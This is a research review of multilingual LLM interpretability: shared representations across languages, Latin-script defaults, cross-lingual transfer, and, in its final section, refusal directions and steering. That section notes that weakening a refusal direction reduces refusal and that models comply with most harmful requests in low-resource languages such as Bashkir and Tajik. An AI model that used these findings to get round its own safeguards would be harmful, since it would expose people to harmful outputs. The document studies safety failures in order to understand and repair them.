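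Neither study rules out another possibility, that models represent English more precisely than other languages. They are trained on far more English text, and they split English words into fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the target words averaged 1.39 tokens in English but between 2.03 and 2.12 in French, Dutch and German. A vector built from English could then be a cleaner version of a shared concept, and its success wouldn't show that the model needs to pass through English.

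Other measurements in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* suggest a shared but uneven space. The vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding a language vector brought the topic vectors closer together, so part of the remaining difference came from the language itself.

The researchers also mixed the states for a question about a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch:

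$$\alpha\, h(\text{Dutch question}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{English question})$$

Accuracy generally stayed between each model's accuracies in the two languages, so the mixture still contained a usable fact. The models were most likely to answer in English.

Both steering studies contradict the idea that a model has a separate workspace for each language, because a vector from English can change what it writes in Chinese. They don't show how evenly the shared space serves different languages. Wu and colleagues also showed that English words can influence text that isn't in a human language. They used vectors built from English number words to change sums such as "4=1+3" into "4=1+2+1", with success rates that reached 90% or more. The model had to add the final "+1" itself to keep the sum correct, which suggests that the vector affected the calculation and not just the next token.

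*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* argues that if languages don't fully share a space of meanings, models may need safety training in each language. As a possible sign of this, it reports that vulgar words appeared in Llama-3.1-70B's intermediate layers more often in Dutch (18.35%) than in English (6.25%) or German (8.13%). However, the differences don't closely follow safety training. Dutch and Mandarin are both outside the eight languages in which Meta safety-trained the model, but the figure for Mandarin was only 7.19%, lower than the 11.25% for French, which is one of the eight. A word in an intermediate layer also need not reach the output.

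### English words or Latin letters?

Separating script from language requires a task in which English words don't help. *The Latin Substrate* used transliteration, writing the same word in a different script. In one example, Llama-2-13B had to convert the word for "tiger" from Malayalam, a language of southern India with its own script, into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The middle-to-upper layers favoured the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared.

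The study then measured how often such Latin-letter pieces were the top prediction with a probability above 0.1. They appeared regularly in the upper layers of five models, whether the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek. They were more common than in earlier research on translation, word copying and filling in blanks. Latin letters may therefore matter most in spelling tasks, so this result may explain less about tasks that depend on meaning.

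The researchers also used steering to change the script of a model's answers. They took 900 pairs of sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its usual script and in Latin letters, and computed the average difference between the two scripts at every layer. When they added this vector to Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered a Hindi question about time management in Latin letters, but still in Hindi rather than English.

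A vector averaged from Hindi and Arabic usually moved Russian, Greek, Thai and other languages into Latin letters as well. The effect was less uniform in the opposite direction, with Polish sometimes shifting towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. The vector seems to encode a broad distinction between Latin and other scripts rather than a rule for converting one script into another.

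To find the parts of the model that control this choice, the researchers turned to attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from other positions in the text. They patched individual heads with their activations from the same sentence in the other script. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads between layers 20 and 30 had a strong effect on whether the model wrote Hindi in Devanagari. The researchers then tested interventions on 70 new prompts:

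| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the top five heads at the first token | 36% | 4% |
| Patch the top five heads at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Switch off the top ten heads | 0% | 20% |

Five randomly chosen heads never changed Latin output to Devanagari. Switching off the top ten heads made the model use Latin letters in a fifth of the Devanagari cases but never changed Latin output to Devanagari. This supports the claim that Latin is the default script. In the other 80% of the Devanagari cases, the output stayed in Devanagari, so the model must have other ways to produce it.

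Heads identified in Hindi or Arabic also changed the script in most of the five other languages tested, which included Russian, Greek and Japanese. This suggests that several languages share one mechanism for choosing the script. But all these languages have established ways of writing in Latin letters and plenty of text in the training data. Languages that people rarely write in Latin letters may behave differently.

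These results are probably compatible with a shared space of meanings, because the five heads sit in the later layers, where the model is already turning its internal state into text. The evidence so far best supports a shared space in which English has an advantage, along with a separate preference for Latin script when the model produces words.

### Does the shared space affect the answers?

If models answer through a shared space, they should do worse when a prompt in another language doesn't produce the internal states that its English version does. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested this on individual multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and divided them into those it also got right in another language and those it got wrong. They then compared how closely the internal states for the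 two language versions matched in each group.

One of their measures tests whether the model can match corresponding answers across languages. Suppose a question begins "I am a cat" and offers "Meow" and "Woof" as endings. The English and French versions count as aligned if each English ending, together with the opening, is closer to its French translation than to the other French ending. The researchers made 33 comparisons, using three such measures, three sets of questions and the languages that Llama 3.1 8B officially supports. In 30 of them, alignment was higher for the questions that the model answered correctly in both languages. Only eight differences were statistically significant, so the link almost always runs in the same direction but is often too weak to establish for a single language.

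Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching to test whether misalignment causes errors. On the Belebele reading test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% of the questions correctly in English and 69.3% in Italian. For each of the 148 questions that it got right in English but wrong in Italian, the researchers replaced a state in the Italian run with the corresponding state from the English run and checked whether the model now chose the right answer.

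The effect of a replacement depends on the token and the layer. Replacing the last token's state in the final layer corrects nearly every answer, but this is trivial because it copies in the English prediction. The researchers therefore also tested the second-to-last token. Replacements there had little effect in the early layers, suddenly began to work at layer 14, and lost most of their effect in the later layers, presumably because the last token had already taken up the wrong answer.

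An English state might still help just because it already contains the correct letter, such as "B". To check this, the researchers also inserted states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. At layer 14, the matching English state corrected 68.9% of the Italian errors. For 41.2%, the matching state worked and the unrelated one did not. The content of the question therefore mattered in many cases, but a sizeable share of the corrections may have come from the letter alone. In a related test on French questions, the model's answers were also more certain with matching states than with unrelated ones.

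The experiment shows that the later layers can use a state from an English run to answer an Italian question, and that many of the errors arise before those layers. It doesn't show that the state has to come from English, because the researchers chose English runs that had led to the right answer, and a successful German run might correct the Italian one just as well. All the test questions were also written in English and then translated, which may favour English. Ravisankar and colleagues warn that pushing states towards English could erase knowledge specific to a language's own speakers.

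Lim and colleagues looked at the same issue from the other side and asked what happens when a model relies more on the language of the prompt. They measured consistency by checking whether a model ranked the answer choices in the same order in two languages. They also measured how many correct answers carry over from one language to another. If *F* is the set of questions a model answers correctly in a language, positive transfer from language 1 to language 2 is

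$$\mathrm{tr}^+(1,2)=\frac{|F_1\cap F_2|}{|F_1|}$$

A model that answers 80 questions correctly in Spanish, and 60 of those also in Hindi, has a positive transfer of 0.75 from Spanish to Hindi. The measure doesn't show that the model learned the answers from Spanish, since it may have learned them separately in each language.

Answers tended to be less accurate and consistent the more a model's intermediate layers favoured the prompt's language over English. On Belebele, this relation weakened as model size increased. The correlation with consistency was −0.4 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, −0.2 for the 7-billion one and 0.0 for the 32-billion one. On a test of everyday reasoning, this correlation was −0.9 at all three sizes, though the test covered only ten languages.

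Correlations across languages can mislead, because languages differ in how much training data they have and how well the model understands them. The researchers therefore tested causation with steering vectors. They computed the average difference between a model's states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added or subtracted this difference. Shifting the states towards English made the answers more like the English ones and improved the smaller models, while shifting them away made the answers diverge and clearly reduced accuracy.

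The shared space seems to help smaller models most, while larger ones may have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in several languages. In tests by Lim and colleagues, however, models answering in Yoruba made little use of knowledge they showed in other languages, and larger models were no better at this.

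## Which similarities between languages help transfer?

The results for Yoruba show that sharing an alphabet with English doesn't guarantee transfer. Dutch shares an alphabet, many words, a common ancestor and much of its grammar with English, so if training in English improves a model's Dutch, any of these could be the reason. To separate these possible causes, researchers look for languages that are alike in one respect and different in another, or they change the text so that only one respect varies. Most of this work concerns knowledge and skills, such as recalling facts or analysing sentences, rather than refusal.

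### Five kinds of similarity

| Similarity | How researchers measure it | Where it parts from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Overlap between the sets of characters | Maltese and Arabic are related but use different scripts |
| Vocabulary pieces | Overlap between the sets of tokens | Chinese and Japanese share many characters but no known ancestor |
| Ancestry | Shared branches in a family tree | Hindi is related to English, and Vietnamese is not |
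| Grammar | Agreement between lists of grammatical features | Vietnamese is closer to English in grammar than Hindi is |
| The model's representations | Similarity of internal states | The result depends on the model as well as the languages |

The usual measure for characters and tokens is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

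$$S=\frac{|V_A\cap V_B|}{|V_A\cup V_B|}$$

Vocabulary overlap depends on how a developer builds the tokenizer as well as on the languages. For example, a tokenizer that ignores capitals and keeps every word whole produces six different tokens for "The hotel is in central Madrid" and seven for "El hotel está en el centro de Madrid", because "el" occurs twice. The sentences share "hotel" and "madrid" out of 11 different tokens in total, so the overlap is 2/11, or 0.18. If the tokenizer instead split "central" and "centro" into "centr" and an ending, the sentences would share three of 12 tokens and the overlap would rise to 0.25.

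Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured shared ancestry using a catalogue of language families. They traced each language's path down its family tree and calculated the share of branching points that two paths have in common.

Measures of grammatical similarity usually come from databases that record features such as word order as yes-or-no values. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) turned these values into a vector for each language and defined its distance from English as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The distance was 0.19 for Russian and 0.50 for Japanese. Where the databases lacked values, the tool they used filled them in from related and neighbouring languages, so this measure of grammar partly reflects ancestry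 and geography.

The measures also overlap in practice. Blaschke and colleagues measured lexical similarity by comparing how words sound in basic word lists, and it had a correlation of 0.87 with ancestry. Grammar is easier to separate from ancestry because, although all the closely related languages in their data had similar grammar, unrelated languages could have similar or different grammar.

### How a model comes to separate its languages

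In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why surface similarity might matter. They studied why a model sometimes learns a fact in one language but can't recall it in another. Retraining large models many times under different conditions takes too much compute, so they trained very small ones, typically with about 2 million parameters, on invented data.

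The data consisted of facts about when and where people were born and died, such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin". The researchers wrote sentence templates for these facts and divided them into two artificial languages whose only shared words were names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. After training, the models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the data.

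The difference arose early in training. Models that later transferred poorly went through a phase in which their internal states grouped sentences by language more than by meaning. To measure this, Blum and colleagues compared states for the same fact across the two languages, *X* and *Y*, with states within one language:

$$\text{Unification}=E\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

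Here *sim* is the average cosine similarity. A score near 1 means that changing the language has little effect on the model's internal state. Across training runs, the score correlated at about 0.95 with how well the model recalled facts across languages.

Whether the model separated its languages depended partly on how much the language of a text revealed about the facts in it. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that hasn't yet learned where someone was born can guess better if it knows the language. Blum and colleagues added new facts that either evened out such differences between their two languages or made them larger. Transfer was worst when the differences were larger, even though the same number of facts appeared in both languages.

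The other property is the language's extractability, or how easily the model can recognise it. Almost every token revealed the language when the tokenizer used whole words. Transfer improved with a character tokenizer, which made the model combine several tokens to tell the languages apart. To check that the weaker language cue caused the improvement, the researchers kept the character tokenizer but wrote one language in lower case and the other in upper case. The model could then recognise the language from almost any letter, and transfer was worse than when both were in lower case.

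Upper and lower case act here somewhat like two scripts. Blum and colleagues suggest that a model can identify Greek immediately from its letters, so it forms separate representations early. When languages share a script, they think this separation happens later, which gives common representations time to form. They use this to explain why other studies found weak links between Greek and other European languages but better transfer between English and Indonesian, an unrelated language in Latin script.

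The experiment used artificial languages rather than real scripts, and these languages spelled every name and city the same way. A real change of script alters those spellings too, as when "Berlin" becomes "Берлин" in Russian, so the experiment may understate the difficulty of transfer between scripts.

In four full-sized open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a language's token overlap with English correlated with how consistently the model answered factual questions in the two languages. The average correlation was 0.69, with a range from 0.43 to 0.85. Languages with high overlap often resemble English in other ways, which could account for part of the correlation.

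### Writing other languages in Latin letters

Romanisation, which converts text into Latin letters, changes a language's script but not its ancestry or grammar. Issam and colleagues used it in a study of small bilingual models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. Each model first learned one of 15 languages and later in training began learning English as well. The researchers tested each model on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which sentence it gave a higher probability. They then placed a translation of the grammatical sentence into the model's first language before each pair. If the translation changed a wrong choice to a right one, they counted it as positive transfer, and if it did the reverse, as negative transfer.

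Seven of the languages don't use Latin script: Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai. For these, the researchers trained a second set of models from scratch on romanised text. Positive transfer increased, and the gap between positive and negative transfer widened when English came later in training. Negative transfer also rose on average, but the increase was not statistically significant.

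That last result is weak evidence because it covers only seven languages. With so few, the test used, in its usual two-sided form, can give a significant result only if at most one language moves against the trend, and only slightly. The experiment also measured how another language affects a model's English, so it doesn't directly show that romanisation would help a low-resource language benefit from English.

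Romanisation also makes the two languages share more tokens, and it makes words that sound alike look alike. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, separated these effects by training 16 models from scratch on four sets of eight languages. Each model's text was in the original script, the phonetic alphabet that linguists use, romanised form or a cipher. The cipher shifted every letter of the romanised text by a number that differed between languages (a shift of four turned "apple" into "ettpi"). With the cipher, the languages still used the same letters, but their words no longer looked alike.

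The models were originally trained on eight related languages in six scripts. The researchers then gave each model some training on three tasks in a target language. The table shows average scores, in percent, for languages absent from the original training.

| Form of the text | Finding names | Labelling parts of speech | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 63.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
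| Phonetic alphabet | 67.9 | 87.6 | 61.6 |
| Cipher | 67.7 | 87.7 | 61.4 |
| Romanised | 71.5 | 88.4 | 62.3 |

Romanised text gave the best average for unseen languages in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and language set. The cipher, which tests the effect of the letters alone, gave nearly all of romanisation's improvement over the original script in labelling parts of speech, but only about half of it in finding names.

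Much of the cipher's benefit came from avoiding a tokenizer problem. If a script was missing from these models' training data, their tokenizers replaced many of its characters with a marker for unknown text, which lost information. Llama 2 and many newer models break unfamiliar characters into bytes instead, so they would probably benefit less from the cipher.

The remaining advantage of romanised text seems to come from longer shared tokens. Jung and colleagues found that overlap in the shortest tokens was associated with lower scores, and overlap in longer ones with higher scores, with a correlation of up to 0.65. Longer pieces often belong to a name or a borrowed word, whereas a single letter means almost nothing. For example, the English word "Canada" and its romanised Korean equivalent "kaenada" share the piece "ada".

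In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested vocabulary overlap more directly. They trained bilingual models, varying how many tokens the two languages shared and whether the shared tokens had similar meanings. Models with any kind of overlap did better than models with separate vocabularies on an inference test and a reading comprehension test, and transfer generally improved as the overlap grew. Sharing tokens apparently helped even when their meanings differed between the two languages. The negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found for short tokens may therefore reflect other differences between the languages they compared.

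Research on Dutch and English shows that the choice of which tokens the languages share can affect transfer, even when nothing else about them changes. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) looked at words that have the same form in both languages. Some also have the same meaning, like "water", while others are false friends, like "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. When the languages shared only tokens for names and punctuation, knowledge of one language had no effect on how the model processed such words in the other. When they shared tokens for all words with the same form, even false friends became easier for the model to predict, which doesn't match how bilingual people read.

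Studies of larger training mixtures found similar results. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much data in one language helps a model learn another, and found more transfer between languages with the same script or family. Script had the stronger effect, which the study attributes to shared tokens. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports that Japanese data help a model with Chinese much more than Spanish data do, although the three languages belong to different families. It attributes this to the words and characters that Japanese and Chinese share. The comparison alone can't rule out other causes, such as Japanese and Chinese texts covering more of the same topics.

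### Grammar, ancestry and internal similarity

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, found differences that script doesn't explain. They trained small models on English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, using the same amount of data for every pair. They then tested structural priming, in which a sentence structure becomes more likely after it appears in an earlier sentence. For example, after a Dutch sentence built like "The cook shows a hat to the boxer", a model should assign a higher probability to an English sentence with that structure than to one built like "The cook shows the boxer a hat". If priming works across languages, the model must represent the structure in a way that both languages share.

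Priming was more robust for Dutch and Spanish than for Polish and Greek. Some models were trained only on the second language from the halfway point and largely forgot the first. All the Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end of training, while the effects in Polish and Greek were weaker. An unfamiliar alphabet can't fully explain the difference, because Polish, unlike Greek, uses Latin letters. But four language pairs are too few to separate the effects of grammar, ancestry and the number of shared words.

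Issam and colleagues compared 15 languages and found that grammatical similarity to English mattered more when training on English began later. They counted the English sentence pairs that a bilingual model got wrong but an English-only model got right. When training included English from the start, these errors correlated only weakly with grammatical distance (0.37, not statistically significant). When the first three quarters of training used only the other language, the correlation rose to 0.74, with more errors for more distant languages. These models were also trained on less English, which may have made them more prone to interference from the other language.

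The similarity of a model's own representations differs from the other four properties because it is partly a result of training. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) reports that language models represent related languages so similarly that their internal states largely reproduce the Indo-European family tree. Models that match the tree more closely also do better on a multilingual inference test, but better multilingual training could produce both the closer match and the higher scores. In Blum and colleagues' small models, internal similarity predicted transfer very well, but it was also a result of how the researchers had arranged the data. Internal similarity may be how the other similarities affect transfer rather than a separate cause.

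### Fine-tuning on Arabic

The evidence so far suggests that training a model on a related language, or at least one with a similar script, should improve its results in the target language. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using seven already trained models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 4,800 reading comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested it on three other Semitic languages and three unrelated languages.

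The Semitic languages differ in script. Hebrew, like Arabic, has an abjad, a script that mainly writes consonants. Amharic uses the Ge'ez script, in which each character stands for a consonant with a vowel, and Maltese uses Latin letters. If relatedness to Arabic helped, all three should have improved more than Japanese, Korean and French. If the type of script mattered, Hebrew should have improved most. The table shows the average score before fine-tuning and the change in each language, in percentage points, for five of the models:

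| Model | Average before | Hebrew | Amharic | Maltese | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | +44 | +22 | +41 | +29 | +32 | +33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | +25 | +23 | +44 | +20 | +13 | +7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | +1 | +3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | +3 | +6 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

Only the two GPT-OSS models improved much, and they improved in every language. The larger one gained 33 points in French, which has no close connection to Arabic. Some of the largest gains were in Semitic languages, but the models had started lower there and so had more room to improve.

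To allow for this, Haj Ahmed and colleagues fitted a regression to all 42 combinations of model and language. The starting score alone explained 48% of the variation in gains. With the starting score held constant, Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. This gap may partly reflect how hard Amharic is for these models. Even when GPT-OSS-120B reasoned before answering, it reached only 61% in Amharic, compared with at least 88% in every other language.

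A language's script explained almost nothing about its gain beyond what the starting score explained. Languages with an abjad gained an estimated 4.85 points more, but the standard error was 4.16, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. Ranking scripts by their distance from Arabic also added nothing useful.

A further test suggests that the Arabic training instead taught the models to answer in the required format, a skill that doesn't depend on the language. When the original models, without this training, wrote out their reasoning before answering, GPT-OSS-120B improved by 41.0 points on average, compared with 33.5 from fine-tuning, and GPT-OSS-20B by 22.8, compared with 22.0. These models could evidently already understand the passages, but they did badly when they had to give the number of the right answer immediately.

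The test of script has a serious weakness, because Hebrew and Arabic share a type of script, the abjad, but not the same letters, so they have few tokens in common. No test language used the Arabic script, which is also the script of Persian and Urdu. The results are therefore evidence against a benefit from sharing a type of script, but they hardly test the effect of shared letters and tokens, which mattered in the other experiments. The comparison also relies on only one test language with an abjad and 100 questions per language.

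### The best predictor depends on the task

The studies also measured different skills. Blaschke and colleagues examined how much the choice of skill matters by comparing three tasks across 263 languages from 33 families. For each task, they trained a system in one language and tested it in others without further training. The two grammatical tasks were labelling parts of speech and parsing, which means working out how the words of a sentence depend on each other. The third task was sorting sentences into seven topics, such as sport or politics.

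They ran the topic task in three ways. One system counted short sequences of characters in the original script, and another did the same with romanised text. A third used internal states from mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google. The table gives the average correlation of transfer with the strongest predictor in each case, and with character overlap where the study singles it out:

| Task and system | Strongest predictor | Character overlap |
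|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Grammar, 0.57 | – |
| Parts of speech | Grammar, 0.37 | – |
| Topics, original script | Overlap in three-character sequences, 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Topics, romanised | Lexical similarity, 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Topics, mBERT | Character overlap, 0.27 | 0.27 |

Similarity in grammar best predicts transfer on tasks about grammar, while surface overlap best predicts it for a system whose only input is strings of characters. These results help explain why earlier studies disagree about which similarity matters. A study of parsing and a study of topics can reach opposite conclusions about shared vocabulary and both be right.

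For the topic system that used mBERT, whether the source and target languages had been in mBERT's training data mattered more than how similar they were. Accuracy averaged 68.3% if both had been, 46.5% if only the target language had been, and 33.2% if neither had been.

A measure can also be useful without being the strongest predictor. For parsing, choosing the source language with the most similar grammar gave a score on average 7 points below the best possible source. The gap was only slightly larger, at 8 points, when choosing by ancestry or lexical similarity, because the closest relatives usually have similar grammar too. Choosing by character overlap gave a gap of 16 points. In the topic task, transfer was poor between languages with few characters in common, but high overlap didn't guarantee good transfer.

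These systems are much simpler than current chat models, and none of the tasks involves writing text. The correlations may not hold for a large model that answers questions, though they probably still depend on the task and system.

### Does script matter less in a finished model?

Script may matter more while a model is forming its representations than after they exist, which would reconcile the romanisation experiments with the Arabic study. Most of the evidence for an effect of script or shared tokens comes from models in their initial training, whereas the Arabic study fine-tuned models that had already completed it. The early phase that Blum and colleagues observed fits this account. If a model has already learned to represent two languages in a similar way, later training in one could affect the other even if their scripts differ. This matters for refusal because developers mostly add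 it after the initial training.

The topic results of Blaschke and colleagues offer some support. On the same sentences, character overlap correlated with transfer at 0.49 for the system that started from raw characters, but at only 0.27 for the one that started from mBERT's representations. The second system could draw on links between languages that mBERT had learned earlier. But the two systems differ in much more than their stage of training, and for mBERT, character overlap still correlated with transfer more strongly than the other measures did.

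Blum and colleagues also found that their small models' internal states still encoded the language even after the models had learned the facts and no longer needed this information. They warn that fine-tuning could lead a model to rely on this cue again. The order of training can also make a similarity more important later, as it did for grammar in the experiments by Issam and colleagues.

The Arabic study can't settle the question because it differs from the romanisation experiments in model size, task and languages, as well as stage of training. Its fine-tuning also taught mainly an answer format, so it involved little transfer of language knowledge for script to affect.

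A better test would vary the script in both the initial training and the test, and keep everything else the same. Serbian would suit this because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Researchers could train several copies of a model with Serbian in one script or the other. They could then fine-tune each copy on a task in Croatian, which is very similar but uses Latin letters, and test it in both Serbian scripts. If the account is right, the script in the initial training should affect the results more than the script in the test, as long as the model has seen enough of both scripts to read them.

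## Is refusal represented the same way in every language?

A model already shares much of its representation of meaning across languages when developers train it to refuse, so refusal could take the same internal form in every language. It could also depend on patterns that only some languages produce. To find out, researchers measure how the model's internal states differ between harmful and harmless requests in each language, then compare these differences across languages.

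### A difference of two averages

The method comes from work on English by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. A researcher gives the model a set of harmful requests *H* and a set of harmless requests *B*, and records the activation vector *h* for each one at a chosen layer and a chosen token near the end of the prompt. The refusal direction is the average for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones:

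$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Averaging evens out differences between individual requests, such as whether one concerns burglary or fraud. Subtracting removes what both sets have in common, which should include much of the information about the language. If the state for a concept is the sum of a meaning part and a language part, as in the account Dumas and colleagues tested, the language part cancels out. Adding the direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse more often, and weakening the direction makes it refuse less.

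Two languages have parallel refusal directions if the step from the average harmless state to the average harmful state points the same way in both. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

$$\cos(r_A,r_B)=\frac{r_A\cdot r_B}{\lVert r_A\rVert\,\lVert r_B\rVert}$$

Suppose vectors had only two numbers. If the English averages were (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the English direction would be their difference, (4, 0). German averages of (4, 6) and (2, 6) would give (2, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 1, although the German one is half as long and starts from a different point. The cosine also does not reflect how widely individual requests scatter around their averages. If the German requests scattered by three units, many harmful ones would lie among the harmless ones, and the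 model could fail to refuse them even though the directions are parallel.

Researchers therefore also measure how well the two groups separate, often with the silhouette score. For each request, *a* is the average distance to the other requests in its own group and *b* the average distance to those in the other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average of *s* over all requests is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

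### Directions in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language. The directions were similar across languages around the layers they came from, near layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers then tested whether a refusal direction from one language affects refusal in others. The English direction did in every model they tried, from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked across languages in the three models they examined further. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages. The researchers concluded that the refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

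This condition partly follows from the method. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer, so few requests remain to average over in a language in which it seldom refuses. Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen, and somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba. When Llama did refuse a Yoruba request, its reply typically began with the token "I", which suggests that it often refused in English. The safety-aligned group is also loosely defined, since it included Thai even for Qwen, which complied with 21.0% of the harmful Thai requests.

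If the directions are so similar, one has to explain why refusal still fails in some languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. These are the silhouette scores for five languages:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
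| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as expected if the explanation is right. But Yoruba scores higher than German in Llama and Qwen, even though both models refuse far more reliably in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if that group lies close to the harmless one. If so, the score is a poor guide to which languages are safe.

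Their other evidence is stronger. In plots of the models' internal states, harmful requests that a model answered lay between those it refused and harmless requests. When the researchers shifted the states of answered requests towards those of refused ones, the models refused most of them. At most 25% still succeeded in any of the six languages tested this way, which did not include Yoruba.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, question the explanation. They extended the same dataset to 23 languages and computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages. They scored each request by its position along this direction and calculated how often a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The result was above 0.85 for most languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing, including several languages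 in which the models seldom refused.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measurements. The silhouette score uses distances across the thousands of numbers in a vector, most of which have little to do with harm, while Aziz and colleagues looked only at positions along one line. Two groups can overlap by the first measure and still be easy to tell apart by the second. Aziz and colleagues also found that positions along this line were lower overall in low-resource languages. A harmful request can therefore be higher on the line than the harmless ones in its language and still fall short of the level at which the model refuses.

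### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

The Yoruba results could have been specific to Yoruba, so Ivanova repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more low-resource languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers, and Tajik is close to Persian. All three use Cyrillic script, so script can't explain why their results differed.

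| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation (silhouette score) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In this model, languages with higher separation scores mostly have higher refusal rates, and Yoruba no longer stands out. Yoruba's separation score was 0.288 in the smaller Qwen model that Wang and colleagues used, so the measure depends heavily on the model and probably also on the layer.

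Only the Belarusian refusal direction was roughly parallel to the English one. The cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at the layer the English direction was taken from. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* likewise reports values near zero for most combinations of four African languages and several models. Belarusian may have benefited from its similarity to Russian, for which developers have a large amount of text, but three languages are too few to separate the effect of Russian data from that of Belarusian's own data.

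Ivanova then added the English direction in each language. The last column divides the fall in compliance by the starting rate, which gives the share of compliance that the intervention removed:

| Language | Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 23 | 96% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 49 | 53% |

The results for Yoruba were much like those for Bashkir and Tajik in the earlier study. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, a reduction of 52%. A direction computed only from English can therefore restore about half of the missing refusals in languages where these models rarely refuse. But these rates cover only harmful requests, so a model that had begun to refuse everything would also show low compliance.

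### Floors and ceilings

The languages in the last table rank differently depending on the column. The intervention reduced compliance by the fewest percentage points in Belarusian, but it also removed the largest share of compliance there. Ivanova describes the effect in Tajik as the weakest because the most compliance remained, but compliance in Tajik fell by the most percentage points, and the share removed was the same as in Bashkir.

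Comparing falls in percentage points understates the effect in a language that starts with a low rate, because a rate can't go below 0%. Belarusian started at 24%, so it could fall by at most 24 points, and it fell by almost that much. Tajik started at 92%, so it could have fallen by up to 92 points.

Comparing the share of compliance removed in each language corrects for different starting rates but can still mislead. Suppose a model refuses once a request's score along the refusal direction passes a threshold, and adding the direction raises every score by the same amount. The number of new refusals then depends on how many requests were just below the threshold. In Belarusian, most harmful requests were already above it, and the rest may have been close. In Tajik, nearly all were below it, some perhaps by a wide margin. Adding the direction could then remove 96% of compliance in Belarusian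 and 53% in Tajik, even if it worked the same way in both languages.

A more informative test varies the strength of the intervention and records how strong it must be to produce refusal in each language. Aziz and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and found that refusal in lower-resource languages peaked only at higher strengths. This fits the idea that requests in those languages start further from the refusal threshold, though some requests still drew no refusal after the intervention.

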